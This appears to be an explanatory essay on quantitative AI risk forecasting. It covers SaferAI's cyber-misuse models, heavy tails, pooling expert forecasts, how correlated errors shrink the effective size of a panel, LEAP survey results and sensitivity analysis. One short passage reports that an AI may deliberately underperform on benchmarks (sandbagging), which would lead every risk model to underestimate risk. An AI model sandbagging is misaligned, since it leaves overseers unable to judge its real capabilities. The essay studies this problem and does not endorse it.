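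| | Attackers | Chance of success | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a weak aid | 100 | 10% | $100 million |
| AI is a strong aid | 300 | 30% | $900 million |
| Average of the two cases | 200 | 20% | $500 million |

A simulation that draws the two inputs separately gives a mean of 200 × 10 × 20% × $1 million, or $400 million, which is a fifth too low. The gap widens if the other two inputs also depend on how much AI helps. For example, attempts could be 5 or 15 and damage per success $0.5 million or $1.5 million, which leaves their averages unchanged. Separate draws still give a mean of $400 million, but the true mean is about $1 billion. The true chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion is 50%, while separate draws give 6%.

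Copulas could represent this kind of dependence. In an exchange under SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers explain that they left copulas out because experts would have to estimate more numbers, and errors in those estimates might outweigh the benefit of using copulas. That concern justifies not asking experts for correlations, but SaferAI could still have run the models with a few assumed values and published the range, as the EPA's rules recommend, instead of reporting only the result for zero correlation.

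A commenter on the post thought the models' lack of feedback mattered more than their assumption of independence. Attackers will work harder when attacks are profitable, which makes damage higher than the models predict. Defenders will spend more when losses rise, and the easiest targets will run out, both of which make damage lower. The modellers agreed that the static structure is probably the models' biggest drawback at present. A fixed correlation could approximate the attackers' response, but modelling the defenders' response requires separate equations.

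### Sampling one expert at a time

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every input from that expert's distributions. Froolow instead took each step from a different respondent. Suppose one expert is sure that AI helps only a little and gives the figures in the first row of the table above, while another is sure of those in the second row. Sampling one expert at a time gives $500 million, the correct average of their views. Mixing their answers gives $400 million and creates combinations that neither expert believes in, such as 300 attackers who succeed 10% of the time.

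The procedure preserves any tendency for one person's answers to be high or low together, even if nobody can name the cause. However, it doesn't preserve dependence within one person's beliefs. If both experts thought the weak and strong cases equally likely, each would report wide intervals for both inputs. The simulation would draw from those intervals separately, and the forecast would return to $400 million. The same uncertainty therefore produces a higher forecast when it comes from disagreement between experts than when every expert shares it.

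Because every expert has equal weight, a few very high estimates can determine the mean. In the one model with human experts, more than three-quarters of the runs fall below the mean increase in damage.

### Bounded inputs and averages

For each input, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two limits. SaferAI fits beta distributions to the probabilities and PERT distributions to the quantities. Both types of distribution have fixed ends, which rule out impossible values but also limit how much of an expert's uncertainty they can represent. A PERT that excludes negative numbers cannot fit a 90% interval whose upper end is more than about 44 times its lower end, and damage from an attack on a power grid could easily vary by more than that.

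A more serious limitation is that the intervals describe average damage, not the damage from individual attacks. Suppose an expert puts average damage between $500,000 and $2 million per attack. If one attack in 10,000 costs $10 billion, those rare attacks alone add $1 million to the average. An expert who was thinking of ordinary attacks will have left them out, and running more simulations won't correct the estimate. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, people find it difficult to judge such extreme events by intuition, and damage per attack probably has a heavy tail.

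Murray and colleagues therefore warn that their method likely underestimates total risk where tails are heavy, and they recommend modelling the tails separately. The cyber study also advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet, but says they are useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first.

### Results and disagreements

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with AI that solves every benchmark task. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase with the 2025 AI, but AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more.

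No single factor explained the increases. SaferAI gives each factor credit in proportion to the logarithm of how many times AI multiplies its mean. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the chance of success would get two-thirds of the credit. The number of attempts per attacker did not get the most credit in any scenario. This calculation uses the four means separately, so it doesn't account for any damage that comes from factors rising together.

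With 2025 AI, expected damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. One reason is that the language model predicted that AI tools would sometimes mislead these attackers or slow them down. The other is that its intervals were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which lowers the mean when the baseline is skewed upwards.

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is the PERT from the earlier example, with a best guess of 10, a range from 0 to 100 and a mean of 23. With AI, the estimator's best guess rises by a fifth, to 12, but the range narrows to 5 to 20, so the mean falls by almost half, to 12. The two reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI made these attacks less damaging, and they show that even the direction of a result can depend on the tails.

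The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but their disagreement about probabilities didn't. This is partly because a 50% chance can at most double, while the number of attackers can grow tenfold.

SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between interval width and distance from the average ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. One estimate was a third of the baseline value without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline.

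### Language models in place of experts

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models to estimate risks because their training data covers much of the relevant technical literature, they can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, and other people can repeat the exercise. SaferAI tested the idea on the ransomware scenario, for which it also had answers from people.

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, total damage would be 97% lower. The actual gap was smaller, but the human experts' estimates still implied increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as those implied by the model's estimates.

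The human distributions also had heavier tails at higher levels of AI capability, where nobody has experience to go on, while the language model's showed no such pattern. The language model sometimes predicted a smaller effect for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though that AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the nine people did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model with different instructions and would share most of its mistakes. SaferAI thinks its totals may be systematically too low as a result, but the true values are unknown, so the human experts' estimates could be too high. Eight of the nine models use only the language model's estimates, which differ most from people's on the factors that can change the total most.

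### An error that affects every model

All nine models assume that benchmark scores correctly measure what AI can do. The scores may be too low because testers fail to get the best performance out of an AI, or because the AI deliberately does badly (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues describe this problem as a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk. They expect that if modellers included the chance of such a failure as an input, it would outweigh every other input.

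As an invented example, suppose the nine scenarios are equally damaging, and that with 20% probability the tests understate AI so badly that true damage is five times the estimate. The mean total is 1.8 times the estimate whether the errors are shared or not. The total would exceed three times the estimate 2% of the time if each scenario had its own independent error, but 20% of the time if one error affected all nine. Adding more scenarios would reduce only the 2% probability.

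SaferAI's own results contain a mild case of this. The public BountyBench rankings lacked scores for newer AI models, so the modellers used the score of an older system, which solved 12.5% of the tasks. They acknowledge that this probably understated the ability of the best AI of the time. Their network can accept a range of possible scores, which would be a simple way to represent such doubts, but the published results use single scores.

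### Estimates for worms and epidemics

Halstead and Righetti (2026) study self-spreading malware that destroys data in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. (John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is not the timelines forecaster Brendan Halstead.) *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covers human-caused epidemics. Both papers treat dependence and tails differently than SaferAI does.

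| Estimate | Dependence | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | Common parents and one expert per run; otherwise mostly independent | Bounded distributions for average values |
| Worms, risk model | Multiplies capability, willingness and damage | Wide 90% intervals, with a worst case near $100 billion |
| Worms, direct estimates | Left to each respondent's judgement | Chance of at least one $10 billion attack |
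| Epidemics | Left to each respondent's judgement | Chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 |

Almost all of the risk from worms lies in the tail, meaning rare but extremely damaging attacks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and that modest changes to the code could have brought the cost to around $100 billion. In their risk model, if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the rare exploits that such worms need, expected yearly damage from the first major attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

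They also asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and accomplished forecasters to estimate the overall risk in 2026. Under the same assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack roughly tripled, and the median estimate of expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The two methods can give different figures because the risk model counts only the first attack.

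The experts, the forecasters and the study's authors agreed on the rough size of the risk, but they disagreed substantially about how willing states are to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level hackers are. Either these disagreements happened to cancel out, or people estimated the total directly instead of calculating it from the inputs. If they estimated it directly, their agreement is weak evidence that the risk model is right.

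The commenter on SaferAI's post had recommended direct questions of this kind because experts can allow for feedback that a chain of multiplied factors leaves out. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the answers. A direct estimate also can't show which step to defend, and nobody can inspect the dependence that a respondent allowed for. It therefore makes sense to collect both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them. SaferAI says it would like to do this but has so far lacked the money and the experts' time.

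Halstead and Righetti finished their survey in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos made AI much better at developing exploits. The median expert expected the capability in their scenario to arrive in 2031 and the median forecaster expected it in 2029, and both dates now look too late. SaferAI's results for the "best" AI also predate this improvement.

For the epidemic study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The institute says the forecasts were for 2028. The median specialist said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities. Asking for one probability avoids multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, and respondents don't have to average over a heavy tail, but it leaves the tail beyond the threshold unspecified. If the chance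 of 100,000 deaths is 1.5% and a power law holds above that point, the chance of 10 million deaths is 0.015% with an exponent of 1 and 0.15% with an exponent of ½.

A threshold is also a poor measure of harm that builds up from many small events. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that AI companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single large attacks, whereas cybercrime causes damage through many separate incidents. If AI doubled the yearly cost of phishing, the chance of a $10 billion attack might not change.

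## Combining experts who share information and errors

Froolow's survey gives a risk of 17.3% or 2.3%, depending on which average is used, and both averages have serious defenders. But no pooling rule can remove a mistake that all the forecasters share, so a panel's reliability also depends on how independent its members' errors are.

### Four rules and their properties

The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give a result somewhere between the lowest and the highest forecast. Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 50% by raising its odds $o$ to a power $a$ greater than 1:

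$$p_{\text{extremized}}=\frac{o^a}{1+o^a}.$$

With $a=1.5$, a pooled forecast of 80% (odds of 4:1) becomes 89% (8:1), while a forecast of 50% stays at 50%. The table applies the rules to three invented forecasts of 1%, 20% and 40%.

| Rule | Result | Property it keeps | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20.3% | Merging outcomes doesn't change their total | Pooling and updating can't swap order |
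| Median | 20% | One wild answer has little effect | Outcomes may not add up to 100% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.6% | Pooling and updating can swap order | Merging outcomes changes their total |
| The same, extremized with $a=1.5$ | 3.9% | Separate evidence adds up | Unanimous forecasters don't get their own answer back |

Pooling forecasts before or after updating on new evidence can change the result. Suppose two forecasters give an event 10% and 50%, and then both see evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Their odds quadruple, so they now say 31% and 80%. The geometric mean of odds gives 57% whether they pool before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 30% gives 63%, but averaging the two updated forecasts gives 55%. Statisticians call a pooling method externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference, as with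 the geometric mean of odds here.

One critic of the geometric mean argues that this property is a defect, because evidence about the event is also evidence about the forecasters. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The forecaster who said 50% would have given the evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and the one who said 10% would have given it only 26%. Weighting their updated forecasts by these probabilities gives 63%, so the arithmetic mean is consistent after all, provided that the weights shift towards the forecaster who thought the evidence more likely.

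With more than two outcomes, the geometric mean can change a probability that the experts agree on. Suppose two experts both give AGI (artificial general intelligence) a 50% chance of arriving before 2035. One puts 49% on 2035–2050 and 1% on later, and the other does the reverse. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three periods and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives a 78% chance of arrival before 2035. Medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts divide their probability among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for every outcome is 30%, and the three add up to 90%.

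The case for extremizing is that averaging forecasts doesn't combine the separate evidence behind them. If two forecasters start from even odds and each finds separate evidence that favours the event 4:1, both will forecast 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16:1 and forecast 94%, which is equivalent to raising the 4:1 odds to an exponent of 2. But if the two had seen the same evidence, 80% would be right and the exponent should be 1. The right exponent depends on how much of their evidence is shared, which can't be determined from their forecasts alone. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a related impossibility result for people who start from the same beliefs. Except in trivial cases, an arithmetic mean that gives everyone some weight can't match the conclusion they would reach by treating one another's opinions as evidence.

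### Sevilla's case and Ord's objections

Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. Besides citing external Bayesianity and some test results, Sevilla argues that the arithmetic mean discards information from confident forecasters. If an outsider says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% whether an insider says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. The choice matters little for everyday forecasts. In Sevilla's simulations, the two rules typically differed by less than 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts lay between 10% and 90%.

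Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, often prefers the arithmetic mean, particularly for decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is a gamble for a prize worth 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of paying off, and another gives it 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean and about 5 using the geometric mean of odds. If the second expert had said 0.0000001%, the geometric mean would value the gamble below 10 even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord thinks it would be crazy to reject that gamble when one of two trusted experts gives it a 10% chance.

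A commenter replied that well-calibrated experts would hardly ever disagree so much unless one of them had inside knowledge, in which case the tiny number's influence is justified. Ord answered that scientists often calculate a probability like $10^{-12}$ from a model and report it without allowing for errors in the model. I think an extreme forecast should count for a lot if it already includes structural uncertainty, and for much less if it is the raw output of a calculation.

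Ord's other examples show that no single average suits every use. Suppose one expert thinks an institution has a 10% chance of failing each year, and another says 0.1%. Its expected lifespan is 10 years if the first expert is right and 1,000 years if the second is, for an average of 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the yearly risks, 5.05%, implies a lifespan of about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds implies about 100. It is a mistake to pool the rate and then treat it as known. Each year that the institution survives is evidence for the lower rate, so the 5.05% applies only to the first year.

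In another case, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. Two of the players look at their own cards, and each says that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would say 0%, so the third player must have it. The right answer is therefore 100%, which neither averaging nor extremizing two forecasts of 50% can produce. Eric Neyman, who studies forecast pooling, has since proposed excluding such cases by requiring that each additional forecast add less information than the one before.

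Sevilla accepted part of this and now distinguishes two cases. When the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, the arithmetic mean is correct. When each forecast is a person's whole judgement, with the alternatives already weighed, Sevilla still prefers the geometric mean of odds. A modeller who can't decide between exponential and superexponential growth should therefore average the two models' probabilities. SaferAI's practice of sampling one expert at a time also amounts to an arithmetic mean. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to classify, because they take the form of whole judgements but often rest on incompatible assumptions about how AI will develop.

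### Tests on resolved questions

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules using forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version did best. A 1978 experiment by David Seaver had found little difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds, but its forecasts all lay between 5% and 95%.

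A forum user later ran a similar comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The log score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more. Lower is better for both.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, equal weights | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
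|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremized with $a=2.5$ | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

The geometric mean of odds scores better than the arithmetic mean in every column, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improves the scores more than switching rules does. The geometric mean of probabilities scores slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, even though the probabilities it gives for an event and its opposite don't generally add up to 1. Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that the event in a question would happen, and this rule gives lower forecasts than the other two. A rule can therefore score well because it offsets one crowd's bias, and it might do worse with another crowd.

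Extremizing has the same weakness. Sevilla found that a milder exponent of 1.5 beat the other rules on recent questions. The forum user objected that, by Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since. The user added that an exponent chosen in hindsight will nearly always look good. An exponent chosen from the previous 100 questions performed almost the same on later ones as the median and the plain geometric mean of odds.

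All these questions resolved within a few years, and most had dozens of forecasters. The results support the geometric mean of odds as a default for ordinary forecasts, but they provide little evidence about how to pool forecasts of a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe, because a test would need thousands of comparable events.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error of $n$ experts is

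$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

For independent experts it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the panel is as accurate as a smaller number of independent experts:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

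Averaging experts' estimates cancels the errors they make separately but not the errors they share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, a hundred experts are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and the last ninety add very little. No panel, however large, can be equivalent to more than $1/0.3$ independent experts.

A shared error doesn't show up in the spread of the answers, because it moves every answer by the same amount. Say each of 100 experts gives a forecast of a date that is typically off by 10 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The answers will have a standard deviation of only about 8.4 years, and an analyst who divides that by $\sqrt{100}$ will report a standard error of 0.84 years, when the true figure is 5.5 years. Measuring the correlation requires a record of many resolved questions, and no such record exists for AGI or an AI catastrophe, so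 the 0.3 is only illustrative.

Recruiting different kinds of experts helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. In another invented case, a panel has 90 machine-learning researchers and 10 economists, with a correlation of 0.6 within each profession and none between them. The panel is worth 2.0 independent experts if every person gets equal weight, and 3.2 if each profession does.

### Where shared errors come from

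Many AI forecasters extrapolate from the same few benchmarks. The most popular is METR's time horizon. Cotra notes that its task suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. If those tasks misrepresent real work, everyone who extrapolates from them is wrong in the same direction. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

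Forecasters may also consult the same published timelines models and the same language models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. AI advice is therefore worth taking, but if all the members of a panel take it from the same system, the panel has fewer independent opinions than members.

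Experts also read one another, and some surveys require it. The University of Queensland (2026) ran a three-round panel on 24 AI risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see their peers' reasoning and revise their answers (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). Discussion can correct misunderstandings and improve each answer, but the narrower spread that results isn't evidence of greater accuracy.

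Panels are not random samples. The AI Digest, which runs an annual survey on AI progress, recruited most of its 421 forecasters for 2025 through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that an aggregate forecast may also move solely because different people are forecasting, which can make opinion appear to change.

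### When the question matters more than the pooling

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked instead when all occupations would become fully automatable, the corresponding date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully. Respondents who imagined people keeping those jobs would have misread the question, because both versions asked what would be feasible, not what society would adopt.

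The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers who gave the probability of an event by a fixed year implied later dates than those who gave the year by which it would reach a certain probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main limits of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring on numbers that respondents have just seen.

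Definitions of catastrophe have an equally large effect. The Queensland experts thought that, without further action, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For them, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The panels had different members, so the definition can't explain the whole difference. But the institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, compared with 1% to 5% for the larger catastrophe.

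Small details of a forecast's wording can decide whether an event counts. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both systems.

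### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Because the panel keeps the same members, researchers can distinguish changes in their opinions from changes in who is answering.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the wave published in June 2026, panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost.

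| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for an 80% time horizon of eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying their median probability of that by the conditional 50% chance of arrival by 2050 is only roughly valid, but it gives an overall chance of 40% by that year. Their conditional 75th percentile is 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

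In 2022 superforecasters were much more sceptical than experts. Hadshar and the institute reported that superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2050 was 20.5%, against 45.5% for experts. The later surveys had different questions and participants, but superforecasters have clearly moved further than experts. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Some individual forecasts changed much more, with 15% of these participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

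One LEAP result also shows how the wording of a pooled forecast can mislead. In 2025 the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" assigns zero probability to a majority choosing it. The distinction matters for the catastrophe forecasts above because combining the slow and rapid scenarios into one risk estimate requires the probability of each.

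### How past forecasts scored

The institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, though the medians didn't beat simple trend extrapolation. On AI, experts and superforecasters were wrong in the same direction, and a median can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

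Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of the AI Digest's forecasters with the results. The forecasters, who expected fast progress, did better on benchmarks.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
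| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Part of the revenue error came from the questionnaire, which gave an outdated starting figure. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure, so the outdated starting figure explains less than half of the shortfall.

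The forecasters also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI autonomy. All three levels rose. Multiplying the probabilities as if the increases were independent gives a 12% chance of all three, but more capable AI would obviously make each increase more likely, so the forecasters may have thought the chance of all three was much higher.

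Results for 2026 are incomplete. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could handle tasks of about a work week and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Cotra was also 80% confident that AI would still be unable to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) already counts that forecast as wrong, because Claude Fable finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours in June.

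LEAP's near-term forecasts also look slow. While the June wave's survey was still open, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, close to the medians for the end of the year. If that horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in early October, years before the experts' median of 2030. But not every forecast has been too low. Extrapolating past growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gave a score of about 169 by the end of 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 166.

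Forecasters' short-term accuracy doesn't show whom to trust about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Weighting panel members by their track records makes sense for forecasting next year's benchmarks, but so far it would hardly change a forecast of existential risk.

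### When opinion has two peaks

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone gave their group's figure, and that the organisers had recruited slightly different numbers from each side.

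| Worried / sceptical | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 12 | 9.2% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| 11 / 11 | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 12 / 10 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 20% |

Replacing two sceptics with two worried people multiplies the median by more than 160, while the arithmetic mean rises by less than two points. The median usually resists outliers, but when opinion splits into two camps it depends mostly on which camp is larger, and therefore on whom the organisers invite. The two means are more stable, but neither matches the view of anyone on the panel.

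Averaging each person's whole distribution would preserve both peaks, but it would still mix disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. Finding out why the camps disagree could reduce the disagreement, whereas a panel that agreed on a wide range would need new evidence about AI to narrow it. Publishing the individual answers, or at least a histogram for each group, lets readers see whether the experts are divided or agree on a wide range.

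## Tests that show which assumptions a result depends on

A reader who has every expert's forecast can pool them by another rule and see how much the result changes. Modellers can test every other choice in a model by changing it and rerunning the model. They should first decide which output to compare, because a choice can have little effect on one output and a large effect on another. In the earlier example of a milestone several doublings away, correlation barely changed the mean wait but greatly changed the chance of arrival within three years.

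### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test runs the model with every input at its best guess, then changes one input at a time to a low and then a high value while the others stay at their best guesses. With 33 inputs, that takes 67 runs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls this the most popular kind of sensitivity analysis in the literature.

Sensitivity tests help find the assumptions worth arguing about. In 2024 Convergence Analysis tested the Direct Approach, a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The forecast depends on how much text an AI must write before human judges can tell that a human didn't write it. Making that text ten times longer moved the median arrival date from 2033 to 2057. Convergence Analysis considered none of the values it tried wildly implausible.

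The test can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two monitoring systems each have a 10% chance of failing, independently, and that an attack does $1 billion of damage if both fail and none otherwise. If the test starts with both systems working and changes one at a time, the damage stays at zero. Both inputs therefore score zero, although together they account for the whole expected loss of $10 million. If the modeller instead starts with the first system broken, the damage depends entirely on whether the second fails.

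Saltelli (2016) calculates that with ten inputs, changing one at a time leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. If every input is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the possible combinations fill a cube, and changing one input at a time only reaches points within the largest ball that fits inside it. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of a square. With ten, it fills only 0.25% of the cube, and with 33, about one part in five quadrillion.

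Testing one input at a time is often enough. If each input adds its own separate contribution to the output, a modeller can learn everything this way, however many inputs there are. A pure product, such as number of attacks times damage per attack, becomes a sum after taking logarithms, so one-at-a-time testing also gives the right ratios. The method fails for thresholds, races and feedback loops, which are common in timelines and takeoff models.

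In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the effect of one input can depend on another. Switching to an exponential curve delays Kokotajlo's date by five years, but most of that delay disappears if doublings take four months. Kokotajlo also doubts that the other inputs should stay fixed in this comparison, because someone who switches to an exponential curve is interpreting long time horizons differently and may also want to change the horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

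A better version varies one input while drawing all the others at random. METR published a plot of this kind for Kwa's eight-input model, showing the median year of 99% automation at each value of each input. Slow automation and steeply diminishing returns delay the date most. Labour's share in research has surprisingly little effect, because computing power and automated labour both grow quickly. This version no longer depends on the starting point, but it averages over the other inputs, so it can hide what happens when two inputs take bad values together.

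### Sobol indices

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and then works out how much of the output's spread each one accounts for. The standard measure is the first-order Sobol index,

$$S_X=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the output, $X$ is one input, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. To compute it, fix $X$ at some value, average the output over everything else, and repeat for other values of $X$. The numerator is the variance of those averages. The index is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody found out the true value of $X$, so it is useful for deciding what to research.

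For the two monitoring systems, the average loss is $100 million if the first system fails and zero if it works. Each system's index comes to 9%. The remaining 82% of the variance belongs to neither one alone, and statisticians call it the interaction. A second measure, the total index, includes an input's interactions:

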